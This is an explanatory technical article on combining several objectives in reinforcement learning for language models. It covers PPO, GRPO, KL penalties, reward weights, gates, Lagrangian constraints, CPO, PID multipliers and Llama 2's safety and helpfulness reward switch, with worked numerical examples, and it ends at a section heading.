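# Training language models on several objectives: reward weights and constraints in policy optimisation

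## How several goals become one training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models are usually scored on whole answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes answers like the better ones more likely. Developers usually want more than one thing from an answer. For example, a system that answers questions from a company's documents should get its facts right, stay faithful to the documents, respond quickly and use a structure that other software can read. Some of these goals conflict, since checking every source takes longer than guessing.

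The policy update uses only one number per answer, or at most one per token. Anyone who trains on several goals must therefore combine them into that number, or leave some out of the scoring and enforce them another way.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

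$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already on the page. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this distribution as a *policy*, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores an answer, and training tries to raise its expected value:

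$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

This is the average score over the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$ and the answers the model would write to them. The average can be high even when some answers are terrible, which limits what this kind of training can guarantee.

The reward may come from a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing the final number in a solution with the known result. In either case, the set-up is simpler than in most reinforcement learning. An episode usually consists of one prompt and one answer, and the score applies to the whole answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

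To raise the average, the algorithm follows the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first factor, the *advantage* $A$, measures how much better the answer scored than expected. Its size and sign determine how far to move, and which way, along the second factor, the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more likely. If two answers score 7 and 8 and the model averages 7.5, the first should become less likely and the second more likely, even though both scores are positive. Subtracting the expected score leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes much of its noise. Since $A$ is a single number, faithfulness, structure and speed have to be combined when computing it.

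### PPO and its clipped objective

Sampling answers is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, though, the model no longer matches the version that wrote the answers, and further steps can do damage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to keep such reuse under control. It tracks how much each token's probability has changed since sampling,

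$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$. With that value, if a token had probability 0.10 at sampling and its advantage is positive, updates push its probability up until it reaches 0.12, where the objective goes flat. If its advantage is negative, updates push the probability down until it reaches 0.08. The minimum matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, updates to other tokens might raise the probability of a token with a negative advantage to 0.15. The unclipped term is then the smaller of the two, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. The clip ignores changes only where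 they would improve the objective, which is why Schulman and colleagues describe the result as a pessimistic bound.

Their evidence came from seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The method averaged −0.39 without a clip or a penalty, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best version of the penalty instead. These results apply only partly to language models. Lambert points out that developers often take just one gradient step per batch when training them, so every ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

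PPO computes its advantages using a *critic*, a second trained predictor that estimates the answer's eventual reward from the text so far. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic for a language model is often a value head, an extra output attached to the network. The advantage is roughly the difference between the actual outcome and the critic's prediction. A good critic can show which tokens in an answer helped, but it is hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token.

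### GRPO and the comparison within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic, mainly to save memory and computation, and put a comparison in its place. GRPO samples a *group* of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. An answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's spread. Every token in the answer receives the same value, so a brilliant opening and a botched ending share one verdict. The advantage then goes into PPO's clipped formula, so that token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

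$$u_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, and maximises the expected result. The last term in the formula is the KL penalty, which is explained in the next part. In the experiment that introduced GRPO, the group held 64 answers, and the model took a single update after each round of sampling. By Lambert's argument, the clip therefore had no effect in that experiment, and only the advantage and the KL term shaped the updates.

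Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers agree. Suppose a group holds eight answers and a correct one earns a reward of 1. If four are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65. If all eight are correct, or none is, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert reports that some developers leave out the division because of this extra weight, while others value the strong push it gives to a rare success on a hard prompt. Prompts where every advantage is zero are less controversial. Many teams filter their data beforehand to keep problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

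### The KL penalty

A model that chases a flawed reward hard enough ends up writing strange text that happens to score well. The usual safeguard charges the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the charge from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

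The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $\beta = 0.04$, an answer ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference loses about 0.09 points. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the output and to hold the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's judgements are valid. In their experiments on style, people judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

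PPO for language models usually takes the penalty out of the reward token by token, so it passes through the critic and into the advantage. GRPO keeps it apart from the advantage and adds it to the objective directly, estimating it at each token as

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is zero where the two models agree and positive otherwise. Many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty altogether, Lambert reports, because their runs are longer and a program that checks answers is harder to fool than a learned reward model.

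Even the simplest training from human feedback had two objectives, human approval and closeness to the reference, with $\beta$ setting the trade-off between them. Ziegler and colleagues found that when they let the policy move further from the reference, it earned more reward but its text became less natural.

### Five ways to impose a demand

Weights, gates and multipliers all influence the model through the score. They make good answers more probable but do not rule out bad ones, so they do not guarantee that any given answer will be good. Length cut-offs and token restrictions apply during generation, so every answer produced under them meets those limits.

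The most common choice is a *weighted reward term*. Each objective gets a score $r_k$ and a weight $w_k$, and the reward is their sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Reward weights set how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another. If correctness has weight 1 and brevity 0.5, gaining two points of brevity makes up for losing one of correctness, whether or not the developer would accept that trade when reading the answers. However, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

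A *gate* removes the bargain by paying one term only if another has reached a threshold $t$:

$$r_k' = \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if } r_l \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A brief wrong answer then gets no reward for brevity. *HMPO* (2026), a method for shortening chains of reasoning, has a similar effect because it multiplies accuracy by a brevity score. A correct answer over the length budget therefore gets zero, whereas adding the two scores would still give it 1 for being correct. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to an answer that is both correct and within a length threshold, and 0 to any other. This leaves no weight to tune, but it also gives a correct answer that is slightly too long the same reward as a wrong one. Under GRPO, if no answer in a group passes, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training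 signal.

The third method sets a *limit on average cost*. A cost $C$ measures something unwanted, a limit $d$ fixes how much of it the developer will tolerate, and a *multiplier* $\lambda$ serves as a weight that training adjusts by itself. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

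where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and the average cost. They use costs of 0 or 1, which makes the limit easy to read. If an answer costs 1 whenever it contains an unsupported claim, $d = 0.05$ allows such claims in 5% of answers. When 12% of a batch violates the limit, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the excess of 7 points; when only 2% does, $\lambda$ falls and the other goals get more room. The developer chooses a rate instead of a price. Ziegler and colleagues had already used a cousin of this device in some experiments, where a controller moved $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value.

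The limit applies to the average cost, however, so very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". If costs can be negative, an answer at −3 and an answer at +2 average −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. The paper prevents this by setting negative costs to zero before averaging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages first and applies its penalty only when the average exceeds the threshold. It accepts that this gives no assurance about single answers, but argues that a rule covering the worst possible answer would make optimisation brittle. If every cost is either 0 or 1, no negative cost can cancel out a violation, but the permitted 5% of violations may still all fall on one kind of question.

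A developer can also build a *budget into the training environment*, most simply by cutting every answer off after a fixed number of tokens. The reward needs no length term, because an answer cut off before its conclusion cannot reliably earn the reward for being right. *PAEC* (2026) observes this in its own training runs, where the cap cut off about a tenth of answers at the start and fewer as the model adapted. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) compared such a budget with explicit length penalties. Under both penalty weightings it tried, the model learned to write as little as possible and accuracy fell to zero. The paper concludes that hard constraints are fundamentally better than penalties for controlling length, but two settings are limited evidence for such a general claim, and Lambert lists Kimi 1.5 and INTELLECT-2 among the reasoning models whose training included some form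 of length penalty. The distinction is also less sharp than the conclusion implies, since *DLER* (2025) classes truncation itself as the simplest length penalty. *DLER* reports using it to cut output by over 70% while beating the accuracy of earlier methods.

The cap guarantees a maximum length only while it is in force. Once a developer lifts it, only the model's learned habits limit length, though these can be strong. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models under different caps and then tested all of them with room for 4,096 tokens; the differences between them persisted. Under very tight caps of 128 and 256 tokens, the average reward stayed near zero for tens to hundreds of passes through the data, until the models learned to answer with hardly any reasoning.

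The last method, *constrained decoding*, restricts which tokens the model may write. At each step a parser works out which tokens could continue a valid output, such as a document that follows a given schema in JSON, a common format for structured data. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest and samples from them. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule as

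$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\, \mathbf{1}[v \in \mathcal{V}_t]}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}_t} p_t(u)}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's own distribution and $\mathcal{V}_t$ the set of valid tokens. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to a friendly opening word, 0.3 to an opening brace and 0.1 to an opening bracket, and the schema permits only the last two. Their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the friendly word cannot occur. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the check runs at every step, so that the text is a valid beginning at any point. A valid beginning is still not a complete document. In the loop that *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) sets out, generation ends when the model draws its end marker, and a length cap that strikes earlier leaves half a document behind.

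The guarantee covers only form. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a response can match its schema and still be false. The schema can also influence the content, because each field's name comes before its value and conditions what the model writes there. Structure and length have mechanisms that enforce them for each answer, but faithfulness does not, because a grammar cannot be used to check whether the next token begins a claim that the sources don't support. Faithfulness therefore has to be included in the score, usually alongside other goals.

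### Four answers and three scores

Suppose a model answers a question from a set of documents, and GRPO samples four answers with no restriction on tokens. Each answer is scored 0 or 1 on three checks: whether software can read its structure, whether the documents support all its claims, and whether it arrived within a time limit. Each check has weight 1.

| Answer | Structure | Faithfulness | Speed | Total | Advantage |
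|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The mean total is 1.5 and each answer lies 0.5 from it. The standard deviation is also 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the spread, as the worked figures of Liu and colleagues imply. The advantages are then ±0.87, in the same order.)

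Answer A is slow but faithful to its sources, while answer B is quick but makes something up. GRPO gives them the same advantage, and it discourages the faithful C exactly as much as the unfaithful D. Adding the three scores removes this distinction before GRPO normalises anything, so the update for an answer with a total of 2 doesn't depend on which two checks it passed.

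## Weighted sums and constrained decision problems before language models

Answers A and B had the same total score, but a reader who checks sources would want A and a reader in a hurry would want B. Engineers and economists had compared options on several criteria for decades before anyone trained a language model on several objectives. By about 2020, researchers knew which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach and had workable methods for enforcing a limit on an objective instead of weighting it.

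### What a weighted sum can reach

One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome dominates it, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes. Among the four answers, A dominates C, whose structure is broken, and D, which is unfaithful. B also dominates D. No answer dominates A or B, so choosing between them requires judging how much faithfulness to give up to save a second.

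Weights express that judgement. If every weight is positive, any outcome that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because an outcome that dominated it would have a higher sum. Bouyssou calls this a "folk theorem" of multicriteria decision-making and adds the "folk remark" that a Pareto-optimal outcome may not maximise any weighted sum.

Suppose a model can answer in three styles, scored on faithfulness and speed. A careful style scores (1, 0), a hasty style (0, 1) and a compromise (0.4, 0.4). Each of the first two scores lower than the compromise on one objective, so neither dominates it. But with weights $w$ and $1-w$, the compromise always has a weighted score of 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no choice of $w$ selects the compromise.

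*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains the failure geometrically. On a plot of the two objectives, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means pushing that line outward until it touches the last achievable outcome. Where the front bulges outward, every point is the last one the line touches for some choice of weights. Where the front curves inward, the last point the line touches is always on one side of the dent or the other.

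They also addressed a problem that occurs even on well-shaped fronts. Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results, because each weight corresponds to a slope of the front. For example, if speed equals one minus the square of faithfulness along the front, then with weights on faithfulness of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the weighted sum is highest at faithfulness values of 0, 0.17, 0.5, 1 and 1. Every weight above two thirds leads to the same endpoint.

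A constraint can select a point where the trade-off curve bends inward. If the developer requires faithfulness of at least 0.3 and maximises speed, the hasty style is ruled out and the compromise beats the careful style, which scores 0 for speed. Kim and de Weck (2005) used this idea in structural design, adding inequality constraints to a weighted-sum method so that it could find points in such regions.

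### What randomising rescues

A policy that flips a coin to choose between the careful and hasty styles averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. By changing the odds, it can reach any average on the straight line between the two styles' scores. Allowing policies to randomise therefore makes the set of achievable averages convex. This applies to language models because they sample their answers, and a mixture of two distributions over answers is itself a distribution over answers.

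The same holds in problems with many steps. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) credits Vamplew and colleagues (2009) with the finding that, with randomised policies, the solutions found by weighted sums are enough to construct the whole Pareto front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) later proved that the average outcomes form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces), and therefore that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum.

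This answers the geometric objection for averages, but three problems remain. One is that policies can tie. With equal weights, the careful style, the hasty style and every mixture of them score exactly 0.5. With any other weights, one of the pure styles scores highest. The even mixture does maximise a weighted sum, as the theorem guarantees, but no weights favour it over all the alternatives, so training need not settle on it.

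The second problem is that the theorem covers the set of all possible policies, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent a given mixture of them. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

The third arises because each reader gets only one answer, and under the coin flip that answer fails completely on one objective. A developer who needs at least 0.3 on both objectives every time should prefer the compromise, even though the mixture has better averages. Theorists have studied such requirements separately. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) covers constraints that must hold at every step, and McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* covers constraints that must hold with certainty or with a chosen probability. The methods in the rest of this section limit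 only averages.

### Constrained decision processes

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, and probabilities for the state that follows. When a language model writes, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph gave the standard treatment of the *constrained* version, which adds costs $C_i$ and limits $d_i$:

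$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \leq d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper behind OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that safety requirements should be expressed as constraints. Their main reason was that a developer can often state a tolerable accident rate, but cannot tell which penalty weight would produce it without running the training. They also pointed out that below some accident rate, further reductions are usually worth little. A weighted sum keeps rewarding those reductions, while a constraint has no effect once the limit is met.

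When a problem's rules are known, linear programming can find the best policy. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) showed that, under technical conditions, some randomised policy with fixed probabilities is optimal if the linear program has a solution. Constraints can make the randomness necessary, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises.

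For larger problems, the usual approach starts from the *Lagrangian*, $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$, which Girgis and colleagues later used with GRPO. With $\lambda$ fixed, maximising it over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r - \lambda C$. The maximum, $D(\lambda)$, is at least as high as the best reward achievable within the limit, because the second term never lowers the value of a policy that respects the limit. Each $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward, and the *dual problem* is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound. This is easy in principle, since $D$ is convex and there is only one multiplier per constraint.

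Algorithms alternate between the two variables. They improve the policy under the current multiplier, measure its cost, and then update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The scheme goes back to work that Kenneth Arrow and Leonard Hurwicz published in 1958. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) brought it to deep reinforcement learning with quick policy updates and slow multiplier updates, so that the policy always has time to adapt to the current price.

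### When the dual problem gives the right answer

The lowest upper bound might still lie above the best achievable reward. The difference is the *duality gap*, and there was reason to expect one because constrained reinforcement learning is not a convex problem in the policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

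The proof uses the mixing argument again. A mixture of the best policies for a strict limit and a loose one meets an intermediate limit and earns an intermediate reward, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit. A standard theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero. In problems with many steps, a single policy can reproduce the mixture because the set of long-run visit frequencies is convex, which Vivek Borkar proved in 1988.

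For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. The bound is proportional to the approximation error and grows as rewards further in the future count for more. They acknowledged that many networks in use do not meet this condition because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution. A language model is less restricted in that respect because it gives each token a separate probability, but the theorem does not give the required model size.

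Their experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal over one of two bridges, avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and the agent failed to learn the task when its policy was very coarse.

Even when the duality gap is zero, a developer who uses the best multiplier as a fixed weight may get the wrong policy. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that a fixed weight is enough "the scalarization fallacy". The fixed-weight problem always has a deterministic solution, while the constrained problem may need a random one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a three-state example in which no weighted reward has the same optimal policies as the constrained problem. The convergence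 theorem of Paternain and colleagues bounds the value of $D(\lambda)$ at the end of training, but not the cost of the last policy.

### A terse style and a thorough style

Suppose a model can answer tersely, earning a reward of 0.6 at no cost, or thoroughly, earning 1.0 at a cost of 0.3. The cost might be the delay beyond some target. The developer limits the average cost to 0.1. If the model answers thoroughly with probability $p$, its average cost is $0.3p$, so $p$ can be at most one third. The best policy therefore answers thoroughly a third of the time and earns an average reward of $0.6 + 0.4/3 \approx 0.733$.

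With a fixed weight $\lambda$ on cost, a terse answer scores 0.6 and a thorough one scores $1 - 0.3\lambda$. If $\lambda < 4/3$, the best policy always gives the thorough answer and exceeds the limit. If $\lambda > 4/3$, the best policy always gives the terse answer and earns less reward than the limit would have allowed. If $\lambda = 4/3$, every mixture of the two answers has the same score.

The dual problem still gives the right value. At $\lambda = 4/3$, the upper bound is $0.6 + 0.1 \times 4/3$, or 0.733, which equals the best achievable reward. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed, so relaxing the limit by 0.01 adds about 0.013. If the model had to always use one style, the best reward within the limit would be 0.6, but the bound would still be 0.733. The difference would be a duality gap.

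The alternating update never settles here. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 1 and the policy adapts fully in each round, the model answers thoroughly for seven rounds while $\lambda$ climbs to 1.4. After that, $\lambda$ cycles through 1.3, 1.5 and 1.4, and the model gives one thorough round for every two terse ones. Averaged over these rounds, the answers are exactly the best mix. But the policy in each round uses only one style, so a developer who stops training gets a model that answers everything in that style.

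A KL penalty removes the jump. With strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each style its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the style's reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. If the reference model uses both styles equally and $\beta = 0.1$, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\left(\frac{0.4 - 0.3\lambda}{0.1}\right)$$

The required mix has odds of one to two, which gives $\lambda = (0.4 + 0.1 \ln 2)/0.3 \approx 1.56$.

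| Multiplier | Best policy without KL penalty | Thorough share with KL penalty | Average cost with KL penalty | Average reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | all thorough | 73% | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 1.33 | tie | 50% | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 1.56 | all terse | 33% | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 2.00 | all terse | 12% | 0.04 | 0.65 |

The multiplier has to exceed 4/3 because the reference model pulls the policy towards being thorough half the time, which is more often than the limit allows. If the reference model were thorough a third of the time, a multiplier of 4/3 would be enough. With the penalty, the multiplier settles at 1.56 under the same alternating update instead of cycling, so a single model can produce the mix.

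### Constrained Policy Optimization

The alternating method may satisfy the limit only at the end, after many updates that break it. A robot learning in the real world could do damage during those updates. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method, CPO, meant to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at each update.

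An update begins with a batch of behaviour from the current policy. From it, CPO estimates the gradient of the reward $g$, the gradient of the cost $b$, and the current excess over the limit $c = J_C - d$. It also estimates how far any small change of parameters would move the policy's behaviour, measured by KL divergence. The Fisher information matrix $H$ holds that information. CPO then looks for the change of parameters $\Delta$ that solves

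$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta \leq 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \leq \delta$$

It maximises the predicted gain in reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the policy within a *trust region* of size $\delta$. The trust region matters because the predictions are based on the current policy's behaviour. They match the true quantities in value and slope at that policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains in restating the method, but can be wrong further away.

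This local problem has a dual with only one multiplier for each constraint and one for the trust region. With a single cost constraint, a formula gives both directly, and the step is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\kappa} H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost and $\kappa$ the one on the trust region. Inverting $H$ would be too expensive, so CPO approximates the products $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that never writes the matrix out. A line search then shortens the step until the batch estimates satisfy the constraints. If no step inside the trust region can meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and moves in the direction that lowers cost.

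Achiam and colleagues proved a worst-case bound on how far one ideal update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \leq d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later steps and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The guarantee can be very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$.

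In practice, CPO did much better than that. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task, while the alternating method often over- or under-corrected. They also tried fixed penalties. For a four-legged robot in the circle task, a weight of 1 led to massive violations, and with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn any reward.

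The method is awkward to use with very large models because $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. The policies in these experiments had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. For the humanoid robot, this gives about 9,000 parameters and about 81 million matrix entries. The matrix for a language model with 7 billion parameters would have $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Conjugate gradient avoids storing the matrix, but each iteration requires a matrix-vector product that takes roughly as much computation as another gradient, and the procedure keeps several vectors with one entry per parameter. The reward and each constraint require separate solves, and the line search runs the candidate model over the batch again at every trial length.

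### PPO-Lagrangian and the oscillating multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian is simpler. It runs PPO on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost and adjusts $\lambda$ with the alternating update. Ray and colleagues compared it with CPO on 18 simulated navigation tasks in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They also tested TRPO, the trust-region method on which CPO builds, with and without a multiplier. The scores below are relative to unconstrained PPO.

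| Method | Reward | Violation of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The simple multipliers more or less enforced the limit and CPO did not, which Ray and colleagues said contradicted the 2017 result. They attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. The comparison was imperfect because they tuned each method by hand and left out a learned predictor of failures that CPO had used in 2017. Still, Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so the reversal did not come from a rival group.

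On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rounded to zero. The robot mostly respected the limit but got nothing done, and a developer who checked only the constraint would miss that failure.

The multiplier also tends to oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explained why by treating it as a feedback controller. The standard update adds up past excesses, so $\lambda$ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost returns to it. The penalty is then strongest when no further correction is needed, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. As $\lambda$ falls, the policy drifts back towards higher-cost behaviour and the cycle repeats.

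Their remedy was PID control, a standard technique in engineering, which adds two terms:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\right)$$

The method keeps the sum of past excesses, $I$, and never lets it fall below zero. The proportional term, with strength $K_P$, responds to the present excess and disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term, with strength $K_D$, responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, the rule reduces to the standard update.

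Raising $K_I$ alone suppressed the oscillations but made $\lambda$ swing between extremes and lowered the final reward. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping rewards high over a wide range of settings. In a noisy task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

Stooke and colleagues made two further modifications that matter whenever a multiplier changes during training. They divided the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large multiplier shifts weight from reward to cost without making the update larger. They also trained separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined score would become outdated each time $\lambda$ changed.

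The scale of the rewards also caused difficulty. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the multiplier that enforces the limit becomes ten times as large, and a controller tuned for the old scale reacts too slowly. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, and learning curves then looked almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. GRPO has a similar problem, because dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards changes the scale from one prompt to the next.

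## Combining several learned reward models, 2022 to 2024

In the robotics experiments, the simulator measured reward and cost exactly. Developers of chat models could not measure helpfulness or safety this way, so they relied on reward models, which only predict human judgements. By 2023 several teams were training a separate reward model for each quality they wanted. They had to decide how to combine the scores into one reward, and whether to fix the trade-off before training or let users choose it.

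### Llama 2's switch between safety and helpfulness

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained its chat model on scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A single reward model would have had to learn both which answer is more useful and which prompts are adversarial, and Meta expected training to be easier with two separate models. Each model was more accurate on its own kind of comparison, but the helpfulness model had the larger lead. On pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness, the helpfulness model matched the human choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On pairs compared for safety, the safety model matched it 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

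Meta did not add the two scores. It tagged the training prompts that might draw an unsafe answer and applied the rule

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores, both between 0 and 1. The result went through the logit function, $\ln(R_c/(1-R_c))$, which stretches out scores near 0 and 1, and then through a rescaling step that balanced it against the KL penalty.

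Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness. If its safety score is 0.16, its combined score is 0.9, which has a logit of 2.2. If its safety score is 0.14, its combined score is 0.14, which has a logit of −1.8. The reward doesn't increase with safety above the cut-off, but it still varies with the safety score below it. A slightly unsafe answer therefore gets a higher reward than a very unsafe one, whereas a gate that gave both a reward of zero would not distinguish them.

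In Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would earn their full helpfulness score. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a flat refusal may score as well as a careful and useful reply. Meta may have reduced this second problem a little by including helpfulness data as a tenth of the safety model's training data, which made the model more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe.

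### Separate scores for relevance, factuality and completeness

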